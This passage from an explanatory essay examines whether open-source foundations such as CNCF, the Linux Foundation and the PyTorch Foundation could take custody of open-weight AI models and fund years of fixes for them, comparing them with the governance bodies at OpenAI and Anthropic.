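The settlement did less to secure maintenance. The Stack had pointed out that it was very unclear who would fix NATS if Synadia stopped. Synadia said it would continue, but the announcement gave no minimum amount of work and no end date. In November 2026 NATS graduated, reaching CNCF's highest maturity level, and CNCF (2026) reported that more than 2,000 companies used it. That month Stevens (2026), in *Data center telemetry runs on NATS as it graduates from CNCF*, quoted two NATS maintainers, both Synadia employees. CNCF had paid over $90,000 for two security audits since 2018, about what the patching team in the first section's example would cost in a month.

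### Who decides at Valkey, OpenTofu and PyTorch

After a transfer, someone still has to decide what the project does. PyTorch, a widely used program for building and training AI models, moved from Meta to the Linux Foundation in 2022.

| | Valkey | OpenTofu | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | The project's maintainers | In 2024, one person from each of five companies | Mostly representatives of paying members |
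| Control over the code's license | Normally the steering committee, within the foundation's rules | Limited by the MPL code inherited from Terraform | The technical project; the board has no say |
| Main source of work or money | Maintainers' employers | Companies backing the fork | Membership fees |

Valkey's *Leadership* lists nine committee members from seven companies, including three from AWS. Linux Foundation projects of this kind typically need a two-thirds committee vote to approve another open license or amend the charter. That would take six of the nine votes, so AWS could neither pass nor block such a change alone.

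When Valkey launched, the Linux Foundation's Chris Aniszczyk said a foundation would spare users "surprise license changes". That is a reasonable expectation, since rival companies would have to agree to a change. The BSD license still allows a company to put its own version of Valkey under stricter terms, but LF Projects owns the Valkey name.

OpenTofu's *TSC Summary* gives its committee the final decision on technical matters, but the committee cannot drop the copyleft license on code that HashiCorp owns. When OpenTofu applied to join CNCF, which normally requires Apache 2.0, a board member asked whether CNCF had requested a switch, and Aniszczyk replied that relicensing was not an option. The board then approved an exception by majority vote, according to minutes published by CNCF (2025), so OpenTofu's inherited license was harder to change than the foundation's own policy.

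PyTorch shows how a company can give up control on a schedule. The earlier charter of the PyTorch Foundation (2025) gave Meta 1.2 times as many votes as everyone else combined for the first year, enough to win any ordinary vote. For a year from the second anniversary, Meta had 0.8 times the others' total, so they could outvote it if they voted together. In both periods Meta could block charter amendments, which need two-thirds of the whole board. On September 14, 2025, Meta dropped to one vote, the same as every other representative. An AI developer could hand over a model in the same way, keeping control while the model is new and losing it on a fixed date.

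The PyTorch Foundation's current charter keeps the board out of decisions about the license for PyTorch's code, so a company cannot get a stricter license simply by paying for a board seat. The people who run the technical project could still change the license.

### Whether any leading model belongs to a foundation

By early December 2026, no leading open-weight model appeared to have moved to an independent foundation. Foundations had instead become hosts for many of the tools used with models. In November the Linux Foundation (2026) reported that its Agentic AI Foundation hosted ten projects. The four newest were Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv and OpenSandbox, which are tools and standards for building AI agents.

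A smaller language model, RWKV, joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023, and its project describes it as the first open-source AI model to do so. The LF AI & Data Foundation accepted it at the incubation stage, which is for projects still in development. But the European Open Source AI Index links to weights for an August 2025 release in the Hugging Face account of RWKV's creator, BlinkDL, so the creator apparently still controls the official download.

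The Linux Foundation (2024) also welcomed the Open Model Initiative, a group that planned to train models under irrevocable open licenses. None of the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from the initiative.

Using a foundation's license does not transfer a model to the foundation. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (Cross, 2026) reports an August 2026 count of 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers under OpenMDW. NVIDIA chose OpenMDW for Nemotron, but it still decides what happens to the next Nemotron model, just as it would under Apache 2.0.

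A developer that transferred its model to a foundation would give up control of a valuable product and might get only publicity and some users' trust in return. Meta gains from other companies' improvements to PyTorch, but outsiders contribute little to training a large model. Public funding does not by itself remove the incentive to keep a model. The Swiss institutions that develop Apertus, for example, still run it themselves.

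### What a foundation could do with a model

A foundation could store and sign the clinic company's original checkpoint so that hospitals could check their copies. It could also keep the sealed safety tests and let auditors use them. These assets would usually survive the developer's bankruptcy because the developer would no longer own them. The foundation could pay outside engineers to write filters and fine-tune corrections.

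Owning a trademark would give a foundation less power over an AI developer than it gave CNCF over Synadia. Thousands of companies already had software built around NATS, so the name was valuable. AI developers change names more readily. If Meta had given a foundation the Llama name in 2024, Meta could still have released its next models as Muse under whatever terms it liked. The foundation could have stopped Meta from calling a restricted model Llama, but Meta no longer wanted to use that name.

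Like anyone else who has only the weights, a foundation could not produce a comparable next-generation model. A nonprofit that trains its own models, such as the Allen Institute for AI, has the data, computing power and staff to do so, but it is itself the developer, so its users need someone else to hold it to its promises.

The transfer agreement could also require the developer to deposit its training code and a record of its training data, and to promise that its engineers will answer questions for two years. The deposit would be far more reliable than the promise, since the developer could still assign those engineers to other work.

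### A budget for five years of fixes

The budget below is invented, but it uses the PyTorch Foundation's 2026 membership fees and overhead charge. Platinum members pay $350,000 a year and gold members $150,000. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. The Linux Foundation keeps 9% of the first $1 million received each year and 6% of the rest.

| Each year | All sponsors | After two platinum members leave |
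|---|---|---|
| Three platinum members, then one | $1,050,000 | $350,000 |
| Two gold members | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Four silver members at $25,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Overhead charge | −$117,000 | −$67,500 |
| **Available to spend** | **$1,333,000** | **$682,500** |
| Patching team and computing | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| One outside audit | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Storage, downloads and legal costs | $30,000 | $30,000 |
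| **Surplus or shortfall** | **$53,000** | **−$597,500** |

Platinum members commit to two years, so suppose two of them leave at the end of the second year. By then the fund has saved $106,000, which adds about $35,000 a year over the remaining three years. After audits and other costs, the fund has about $638,000 a year for patching, a little over half the cost of the full team.

If a foundation like PyTorch's ran short of money, nobody would have to make up the difference. The PyTorch Foundation's charter forbids the board from committing to spend more than it has raised, and the Linux Foundation does not have to do any work that those funds do not fully cover. Such a foundation would be a steward under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so it would not owe users five years of fixes either.

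Sponsors are also likely to leave together. A cloud company pays to maintain a model while its customers use it, but loses interest once most of them move to a newer one. Hospitals still using the old model need fixes, but few could afford to replace a platinum member's dues.

The developer could avoid this by paying for all five years at release. Ignoring interest and inflation, the work costs $6.4 million, so at the same overhead rates the developer would have to give about $6.84 million. It could not save money later by abandoning the model, so K in the inequality would be close to zero. The foundation would have to be free to hire other engineers, and the developer must have no right to a refund. Otherwise the developer might find a reason to end the arrangement early.

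A permanent fund would cost much more. If it could safely spend 4% of its value each year, it would need $32 million to pay for the same work indefinitely. Few models would justify that expense, since their users will eventually move on. A five-year fund with a small reserve for storage afterwards seems a better use of the money. Even this fund might not be enough if a serious fault required a full retraining.

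### Control bodies inside OpenAI and Anthropic

A body that controls a developer can order its engineers to fix something, but an outside foundation cannot. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it so that the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

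Directors chosen in this way could tell the company to keep fixing an old model with the original data and staff, which would solve the outside foundation's biggest problem. But neither body exists to look after people who run old checkpoints. OpenAI's directors could conclude that its engineers would benefit humanity more by making the next model safer. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so we can't learn from its trust how such a body would treat users of open weights.

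Who can amend a body's rules also matters. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of its stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Outside foundations can change their rules too. CNCF's board amended its charter by an email vote in May 2025 (CNCF, 2025). The change dealt with licenses for technical standards and seems harmless, but users of CNCF's software did not vote on it.

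Users generally cannot enforce the rules of any of these bodies. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Stockholders can sue over that duty only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. A hospital that only uses a model has no such right under Delaware law. Attorneys general can act if the OpenAI Foundation misuses charitable assets, but they decide which cases to bring.

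The Linux Foundation is an Oregon mutual benefit corporation, a legal form for nonprofits that mainly serve their members. A hospital company with 3,000 employees could join the PyTorch Foundation as a Silver member for $50,000 a year, plus $15,000 for the required Linux Foundation membership, but it would not get its own board seat. Silver members share one representative for every ten members, with a minimum of one and a maximum of three, and the board chooses them. A nonprofit hospital could join for free, but the board can decline to seat anyone from that group.

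A developer and a foundation could state in the transfer agreement that anyone running the model may enforce certain duties, such as keeping the files online and spending the fund only on fixes. This would settle whether users can enforce the terms, a question Software Freedom Conservancy has had to litigate against Vizio. If the foundation is worried about thousands of separate lawsuits, the agreement could give the right to an association of users instead.
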